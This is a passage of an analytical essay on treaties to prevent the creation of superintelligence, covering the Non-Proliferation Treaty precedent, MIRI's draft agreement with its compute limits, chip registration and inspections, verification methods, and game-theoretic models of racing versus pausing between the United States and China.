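Aschenbrenner models his bargain on a later precedent, the nuclear nonproliferation regime, and calls it "the only path that's been shown to work". But by the time states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb. The treaty was a bargain between rival superpowers that could destroy each other and wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. The two had submitted identical drafts the year before.

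The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise not to get any and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Any member can leave with three months' notice. Inspectors can report violations to the Security Council, where each of the five has a veto. The treaty avoided the disputes that had defeated the Baruch Plan by requiring very little of the strongest states.

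The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The treaty isn't the only reason, because many states never wanted a bomb and others had American or Soviet protection. But most members also gained from knowing that their neighbours had promised not to build one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reasonably counts the treaty and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for governing AI.

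The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that a later treaty could last. About 190 states have lived with its openly unequal terms for decades, even though the five recognized nuclear powers have kept their weapons. States without superintelligence might accept a similar arrangement if it protected them from one another. However, a state that distrusted one superpower during the Cold War could turn to the other, whereas a sole owner of superintelligence would have no rival of equal power for them to turn to.

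Followers would also know that strong states have broken some of their promises. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Four nuclear-armed states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, ran a secret weapons programme, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so sharing the benefits of a technology can help a follower build the weapon. Membership doesn't guarantee access for inspectors either, as Iran's refusals since 2025 have shown.

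Four failures among nearly 200 states is a good record for nuclear weapons, because deterrence has so far kept the extra arsenals from being used, but a first mover that believed a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone would consider it a poor one. A treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also let the states that already had superintelligence keep it. The closest parallel is therefore an agreement between the United States and China, after both had built superintelligence, to stop everyone else. Such a treaty is easier to imagine than Chinese submission to an American monopoly, but it would come only after the "race then prevent" strategy had failed to stop China, the most important follower.

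### How long a treaty would take

Almost 25 years passed between the first atomic test and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry into force in 1970. Other nuclear agreements were slow too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START arms reduction treaty in 1991.

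A first mover would probably have about a year before its nearest follower caught up. If the cost of repeating a $10 billion training run fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about $500,000 after nine years. By then negotiators would need the consent of almost every government and a way to control private groups.

Governments can sometimes agree faster. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to settle the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they had been discussing a test ban for years, and they finished quickly partly because they left out underground tests, which had raised the hardest arguments about inspection. A superintelligence treaty couldn't leave out hidden projects, since those would be the main danger.

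Superintelligence could draft texts, find compromises and design inspections very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect some new treaties and institutions to take years, because people have to negotiate and approve them. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing on most of the text beforehand, as MacAskill hopes they would before his one-month convention. Without that preparation, the winner would need to freeze other projects immediately and, while the talks went on, impose the freeze by force on states that had agreed to nothing.

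## How an agreement before anyone builds it would work

Under a prior agreement, governments would settle the limits, inspections and penalties while nobody has a superintelligence to protect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted such a treaty, with 15 articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers had worked out how to make it safe, which could take decades.

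### A core of two states

The treaty starts with the United States and China because neither can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, another state would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two governments would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and both would have to agree to any decision. A technical body under a director-general would handle the daily work, and either government could veto what it did. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

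Other members would have no vote. The Council could invite some of them to its debates but could amend the treaty without their consent. Two governments can adapt rules to a fast-moving technology more easily than 190 can. The drawback is that most members would consent to the treaty when they joined and then have little say in how it changed.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its membership in an agreement would be awkward because China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

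### The ban and the training limits

Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone on their territory to do so. The draft defines it as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It would treat anyone who exceeded the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

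| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of training. Developers had published the weights of many of the models above the limit, so governments couldn't stop people from running them. The separate limit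 on further training is meant to stop people from making these models much more capable.

### Registering and watching the chips

Governments could enforce these limits only if they knew where the chips were. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it under monitoring at a declared site. Companies would still own their chips, and big data centres could stay where they were, but some small clusters would have to move. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

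Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because a cluster that small would take a long time to exceed the training limit. They also estimate when authorities would have registered clusters of each size.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
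| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The estimate for 16 chips conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline. An owner could do little harm with one cluster of that size in the extra time, but could do more by linking several.

Members would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre and halt production wherever tracking failed. The Council could also cap yearly output so that no state stockpiled chips for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need American and Chinese approval, even between members. The rule for equipment would be stricter because a chip becomes obsolete within a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a state long after it had left the treaty.

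Inspectors would then have to distinguish running an existing model, which the treaty allows, from training a large new one. With 2025 methods, training moves far more data between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between chips so that a data centre could run a chatbot but couldn't train a large new model. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

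### Limits on research

Members would also have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would cover research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many scattered sites. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

Governments would enforce this mainly by keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials could interview them, monitor their job changes and place auditors in former AI labs. Governments could also pay them to do other work. Starting in 1994, an international centre did this for Soviet weapons scientists so they would have less reason to sell their skills.

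The restrictions on research are the part of the treaty most likely to fail. The United States has restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. But a nuclear physicist still needs uranium or plutonium to build a weapon, while a few programmers could test a new approach to AI on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies would have more trouble finding such a group than finding a large project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also acknowledges that published work on detecting forbidden research could help people hide it.

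### How members would check on each other

The United States and China would each verify compliance with their own satellites and intelligence agencies, so neither would have to trust a neutral inspectorate. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both. Members would promise not to interfere with this monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. People working on a secret superintelligence project might fear it too, so whistleblowers could be more common than in ordinary weapons programmes.

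A member that suspected a violation could ask for a *challenge inspection*. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union wouldn't give up its veto. This draft gives both powers a veto, and probably neither would sign without one. With these vetoes, the treaty would restrain the two most likely violators mainly through what each could discover about the other and what each feared the other would do, though blocking an inspection would at least warn the other.

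### How membership would grow

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the treaty in stages. The two governments could begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They could then exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems, give notice of large training runs and try out inspections before committing to limits. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz reported in September 2026 belongs at the start of this process. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

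Other states would have practical reasons to join. In an essay on countries that stay outside the treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that members get access to the coalition's supervised computing and that rich members pay for much of the monitoring. Outsiders would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members might also refuse to buy their AI services. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make state-of-the-art chips.

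A country outside the treaty could still undermine it without building a superintelligence itself. It could recruit researchers from member states or host work that a company couldn't legally do in a member state. Its companies could also save money by ignoring the rules, which would give their competitors a reason to lobby against the treaty. The draft therefore forbids members and their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere.

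### States that refuse to join

A member would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, it could use what the draft calls *protective actions*, which include cyberattacks on a project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It couldn't annex territory or overthrow a government, and it would have to stop once the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

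Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article covers responses to an armed attack, and a state that had never signed the treaty would hardly accept that training an AI model counted as one.

A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large computing clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it after it left if it tried to build a superintelligence.

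A prior agreement therefore also rests on coercion, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Katzke and Futerman expect little enforcement to be necessary, because the prospect of conflict might be enough to restrain leaders once they understood the danger. That may be true of leaders who share the alarm, but most holdouts would not share it.

Even a core agreement between the United States and China might begin with a threat. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten severe limits on trade to get a mutual deal.

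Unlike a first mover, the two leading AI powers would use coercion together, and before anyone had built a superintelligence. A holdout therefore couldn't turn to one of them for chips or protection against the other. China, probably the hardest target under "race then prevent", would be one of the enforcers. There would also be fewer projects to stop, which matters a good deal because a single failure would defeat the strategy.

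The coalition would also act before any superintelligence existed, so it would be looking for large, unfinished projects, and nobody could have hidden a finished copy. If the first strike failed, there might be time for another.

But the coalition would have no superintelligence to help it find sites or design weapons. A nuclear-armed holdout such as North Korea could deter the coalition, just as it could deter a first mover. And if the violator were the United States or China, enforcement would mean a confrontation between nuclear powers.

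### Whether checking would expose too much

Katzke and Futerman think states could verify such an agreement, while the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe think AI is among the hardest technologies to control. Both pairs base their judgment on the idea that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't built into much else that a state wants to keep secret.

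Inspectors can check a nuclear reactor without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspecting AI would reveal far more, because inspectors would have to see secret algorithms and training data to learn what a model was for. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control and consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail. They think one covering only superintelligence would work better, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on superintelligence. A state could also keep its big training clusters away from its military computers, so that inspectors would see little besides the clusters. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to train across many sites or needed much less computing.

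Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a race is worth 1, racing alone is worth 2, and holding back while the other state races is worth 0. (These are their numbers, with two swapped to match their description of the game.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even mediocre inspections might provide enough reassurance.

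The answer changes a great deal if racing alone looks more attractive. If racing alone is worth *v*, restraint is better only if *p* > 1 / (11 − *v*).

| Value of racing alone | Confidence a state needs that the other will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

Governments that expect to lose control of any superintelligence they build belong near the top of the table, and those that expect to keep control near the bottom. For governments near the bottom, even perfect inspections would help only if they led to a penalty for cheating.

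### The cartel proposal

Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to control AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards and audit one another's compliance. Military systems might carry a hidden digital mark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks. States outside the cartel would have to accept the standards to get advanced military AI, much as countries have to accept safeguards to buy civilian nuclear technology.

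Companies may join for commercial reasons. Buyers sometimes pay more for certified products, such as timber from well-managed forests. Companies also fear exclusion. The American chemical industry backed the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because it could have lost $600 million a year in sales if the United States had stayed out. Governments can also make compliance cheaper, as customs agencies do by policing the trade in conflict diamonds.

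The cartel is a sensible way to keep an arms race visible, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that it works only if the first state to reach AGI doesn't gain a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its rivals. If it does, they think the temptation to cheat may be too strong for any agreement. The draft treaty has the same problem, and its supporters have to persuade leaders that a superintelligence would destroy its owner instead of giving it the advantage they expect.

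Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one or two powers could police AI, and cite DeepSeek's progress despite American limits on chip exports. But China was the target of those limits. An agreement that made China an enforcer would leave any remaining holdout with far fewer places to get chips.

### What inspectors could do now

Inspectors are much better prepared to count chips than to judge what an AI model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre visits as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which includes taking chips apart and looking for active deception, isn't yet feasible.

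| Method | What it could reveal | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Whether a declared site has the chips its owner reported | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now, but untested against serious concealment |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Possible with existing technology |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the owner described the work honestly | Early, and dependent on access to the site |
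| Monitors built into chips | What chips are doing, from a distance | Probably two to five years from resisting a capable state |
| Tests of finished models | Whether a model is dangerous | Early |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100s for a site detectable by satellite comes from a single analysis, so the evidence is weaker than it may seem. This treaty would most need the United States and China to check each other's enforcement of the rules at home, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the two countries would do so.

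Governments could test some verification methods before negotiating a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate exported chips by having a trusted server send a message to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. Export officials could find the weaknesses in this method while using it against smugglers. The method would only detect violations, so someone would still have to act on them.

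Monitors inside chips would be less intrusive than foreign inspectors, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. But the two countries never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it.

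The inspectors at that factory stayed outside the buildings, so they could check one fact without learning many others. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could similarly make AI agreements credible without exposing secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds workable approaches for some agreements even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, partly through calculations that keep the underlying data private. It finds detailed rules for AI in weapons much less promising and expects them to meet severe political resistance.

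These findings support Vaynman and Volpe on military AI and Katzke and Futerman on the largest training runs, but they don't settle what to do about a finished model. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable test for detecting harm in advance. The draft treaty mostly avoids this problem by limiting how much training anyone can do.

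Chinese and Western researchers are now working on these questions together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, though they also discuss its limits.

### Secret and open cheating

A state that wanted to cheat could begin with unrecorded chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government might not know where all of them are, and the American government would suspect it of hiding some.

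How much harm a hidden cluster could do depends on its size. Suppose that training a superintelligence takes 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit, though nobody knows the real figure. With today's chips, 1,000 hidden H100s would then need 32 years, 10,000 would need about three years and 100,000 would need four months. The treaty could therefore survive a good deal of small-scale cheating, unless training came to need much less computation or became much easier to split among small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises this danger.

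A state could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would force such a state to spend perhaps a decade or more rebuilding. They rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Under their draft, the other members might have only weeks or months to respond, although they would know exactly where the chips were.

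Members could make open cheating harder by giving the United States and China switches that could permanently disable each other's clusters. They could also build chips that stop working unless several governments renew the chips' licences. The draft requires neither measure, and both would need hardware that the two sides trusted.

### How better methods would erode the limits

If training becomes more efficient, any fixed limit on computing power allows more capable systems. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, authorities would have to cut the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster by two thirds every year to keep the same level of protection. They would soon be trying to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

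The ban on research is supposed to prevent this. The table shows how long the limits would last if it only slowed progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until one chip can do the work of 16 today | Years until a run of 10²⁴ operations matches one of 10²⁷ today |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.2 | 3 |
| Threefold | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 72 |

To last about 30 years without monitoring individual chips, the treaty would have to limit progress to roughly 10% a year. That means stopping nearly all the relevant research worldwide, including secret research.

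Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed for training about sevenfold. A secret discovery on that scale could make the limits unsafe before inspectors noticed. The voting rules make this worse, because the Council has to approve any lasting cut, and either the United States or China could block one it found inconvenient. The old limit would then become weaker every year.

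The treaty may also have to cover how people use existing AI. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models of the time didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the treaty could leave people free to run them. That assumption is less safe in late 2026, when coding agents do a great deal of AI engineering. If existing models can automate much of the research, inspectors will have to check what people use them for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Checking use is much more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues warn that it might become impossible. Their draft would work best if governments adopted it before AI reached that stage.

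### The burden of lasting for decades

The treaty has no end date. Members would lift its limits once researchers had a years-long record of making AI safe and governments could prevent misuse, among other conditions. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger a lot but might not be long enough, so they want a treaty that can last for decades if needed.

Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by using AI to do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may not be good enough to solve the problem, while more capable systems may be too dangerous to use. Their treaty would largely rule out this approach, because it aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research. If the companies are right, the treaty would make the wait much longer than necessary.

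Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that the world has gone more than 80 years since the first atomic bomb without a large-scale nuclear war, and suggest that a similar delay for superintelligence might be enough. But nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because leaders have seen what the bombs do, and a successful ban on superintelligence would produce no such evidence. New leaders might come to see the danger as speculative, while the growth and medicine they were giving up would be obvious. The 1987 missile treaty was also meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

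Even leaders who still believed in the danger might eventually abandon the treaty. If they suspected a secret project they couldn't find, they would have to choose between trusting the treaty and racing to build a superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could face this choice.

### Abuse by the enforcers

A state could use the treaty as a pretext for attacking a rival, since any member may strike before the Council approves. The Council would review the attack afterwards and could recommend penalties if it found the attack unnecessary or disproportionate. But the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, just as permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The ban on seizing territory and overthrowing governments would therefore mainly restrain states that aren't on the Council.

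Governments could also abuse the exception for sensitive sites. The draft allows lighter inspections at military and intelligence data centres so that foreign inspectors don't learn their secrets, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project there.

Governments could also turn the monitoring against their own citizens. They would have records of who owned large clusters, what researchers were working on and where they worked. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give one to ten people almost unchecked power. They also propose limits on the new authorities' powers and oversight by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but it does little to reassure people whose government already uses surveillance to suppress dissent.

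The two powers' distrust of each other would provide some protection, since each would have reason to expose the other's abuses. But if both benefited from an abuse, the other members couldn't outvote them, and any member that left would have to give up its large clusters.

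## Whether governments would agree in time

Even a well-designed treaty is useless if governments won't sign it until one of them has a superintelligence. Whether they sign earlier depends on how they weigh winning the race to build one against the risk of losing control of it, and a serious scare could change their minds.

### When holding back is worth it

In game theory, an outcome is *stable* if no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both states race, although both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, both holding back and both racing are stable, so two states that would rather hold back can still end up racing because neither is sure the other will hold back. A treaty has to punish cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it may be enough to let each side see what the other is doing.

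Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show how the same two countries could be in either situation. Each country develops AI at a normal pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the other country *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

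(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If *c* is larger, the countries are in a trust dilemma.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and a country that doesn't accelerate has a 20% chance of beating one that does. Accelerating alone then adds 2.4 to a country's expected benefit. The table shows each outcome's value to one country when the shared cost is below 2.4 and when it is above.

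| Outcome | Value if *c* = 1 | Value if *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

In this model, each country is tempted to break an agreement if a catastrophe would do the lower level of harm, but not if it would do the higher. But a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too, however great the harm, because both suffer it in full as soon as either speeds up. Fear of a catastrophe is therefore not enough to make a country slow down. It must also expect its rival to slow down, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

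In a longer version of the model, the race lasts for many rounds. In each round there is a probability *q* that somebody gets AGI, which ends the race, and until then both countries earn something from the AI they have. If *g* is how much more a country earns in a round by keeping to the normal pace than by breaking away, both can keep to the normal pace when

(*q* / (1 − *q*)) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *g*

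In the example with a cost of 1, the term in square brackets is 1.4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, *g* has to be more than about 0.16. If the chance is 50%, *g* has to be more than 1.4. An agreement between governments that see little danger in AGI would therefore become harder to keep as AGI approached. If they see more danger, as in the example with a cost of 4, the term in brackets is negative, and the approach of AGI gives both countries more reason to hold back.

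Abraham and colleagues also find that two countries can keep an agreement by each threatening to race permanently if the other cheats, but this threat weakens as AGI approaches.

Root's model is more pessimistic. It begins as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation against proliferation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. The two RAND models differ on whether repeated rounds help, but in both of them cooperation depends on the danger being large enough.

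### How large the danger has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, estimate how large. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −*C*, so *C* is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win.

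A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses has none. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% thought there was at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

Racing also makes a state more likely to win. How much more depends on σ, which measures how uncertain the contest is. When σ is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. For equal states, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to two thresholds:

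*C*₁ = *W*(1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1

*C*₂ = 0.85*W*(exp(0.15/σ) − 1) / 0.3 − 1

Below *C*₁, a state races even if its rival pauses, and above *C*₂, it pauses even if its rival races. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table gives each outcome's value to one state at costs in each of the three ranges.

| *C* | Both pause | Only this state races | Only its rival races | Both race | Stable outcomes |
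|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

If the loser gets half as much as the winner (*W* = 0.5), the thresholds fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because racing then improves a state's chances less. With *W* back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

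When *W* is 1, a *C* of 1.6 means that the loss in going from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the gain in going from defeat to victory. Someone who thinks human extinction is vastly worse than foreign domination would put *C* far above 8.9. A leader who thinks living under the rival would be almost as bad as dying would put it below 1.6.

Few races are between equals, so the next table gives the results of the same formulas for a leader and a weaker rival, again with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. The first column is the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

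| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Leader pauses, rival races | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

The weaker state is harder to persuade. With a 73% chance of winning, the leader would join a mutual pause if *C* were above about 0.4, because it would probably win anyway, but its rival would join only if *C* were above 2.8. To get an agreement, the leader would probably have to offer its rival something in return for giving up its chance to overtake.

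### What followers would change

In this model, a "pause" means developing superintelligence slowly enough to make it perfectly safe, so one state still wins when both pause. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, nobody would have a superintelligence. Suppose instead that pausing means building nothing, each state values a lasting moratorium at 0.5, and a state that races alone is sure to win. With *W* = 1, breaking the moratorium is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 if *C* is below about 2.3.

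This change also removes the range in which a state would pause alone. If its rival is racing, a state that builds nothing still faces a 15% risk of catastrophe and has also given up its chance of winning. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, no level of fear is enough without an agreement. (Two racing projects might be more dangerous than one, which would give a state some reason to stop by itself.)

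The model also ends when somebody builds the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own, which would affect both the choice to race and the chance of losing control. Later superintelligences would lower *W*, because an advantage that lasts a year is worth less than a permanent one. They would also add to the danger. If each project has an independent 15% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 28% with two projects and 39% with three.

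The next table adds followers to the moratorium example, on the assumption that the moratorium would have stopped them too and that the winner gets 0.5 instead of 1 if other states catch up.

| What happens after a state breaks the moratorium and wins | Breaking it pays if *C* is |
|---|---|
| Nobody follows | Below 2.3 |
| The winner stops every follower, at a cost of 0.2 | Below 1.0 |
| Two followers succeed, but the winner keeps its advantage | Below 0.3 |
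| Two followers succeed and catch up | Never low enough |

The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether a government expects to be able to stop followers. If it believes it can stop them all easily, it will count only its own 15% risk and expect to keep the whole prize. If it expects a rival with nuclear weapons to catch up within a year, it has little reason to break a moratorium, even if it isn't very worried about losing control.

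Followers also make a moratorium harder to keep. Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be rational in fewer situations if more than two states could build superintelligence. A moratorium that left out a third capable state would be worth much less than 0.5 to the first two.

### What the two governments say about the danger

Governments act on what they believe *C* and *W* to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising. They cite open letters by leading researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British AI summit in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence about researchers and the public but weaker evidence about the people who would sign a treaty. One of their examples of government action is Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety,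 which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race. In September 2026 he called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of spreading fear to give the United States the advantage. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both reactions. Asia Times (2026) reported that when Washington proposed AI talks that summer, Chinese commentators took it as a sign that the Americans feared losing. Each side treated the other's warnings as a trick, but in a trust dilemma a government's alarm reassures its rival only if the rival thinks it is sincere.

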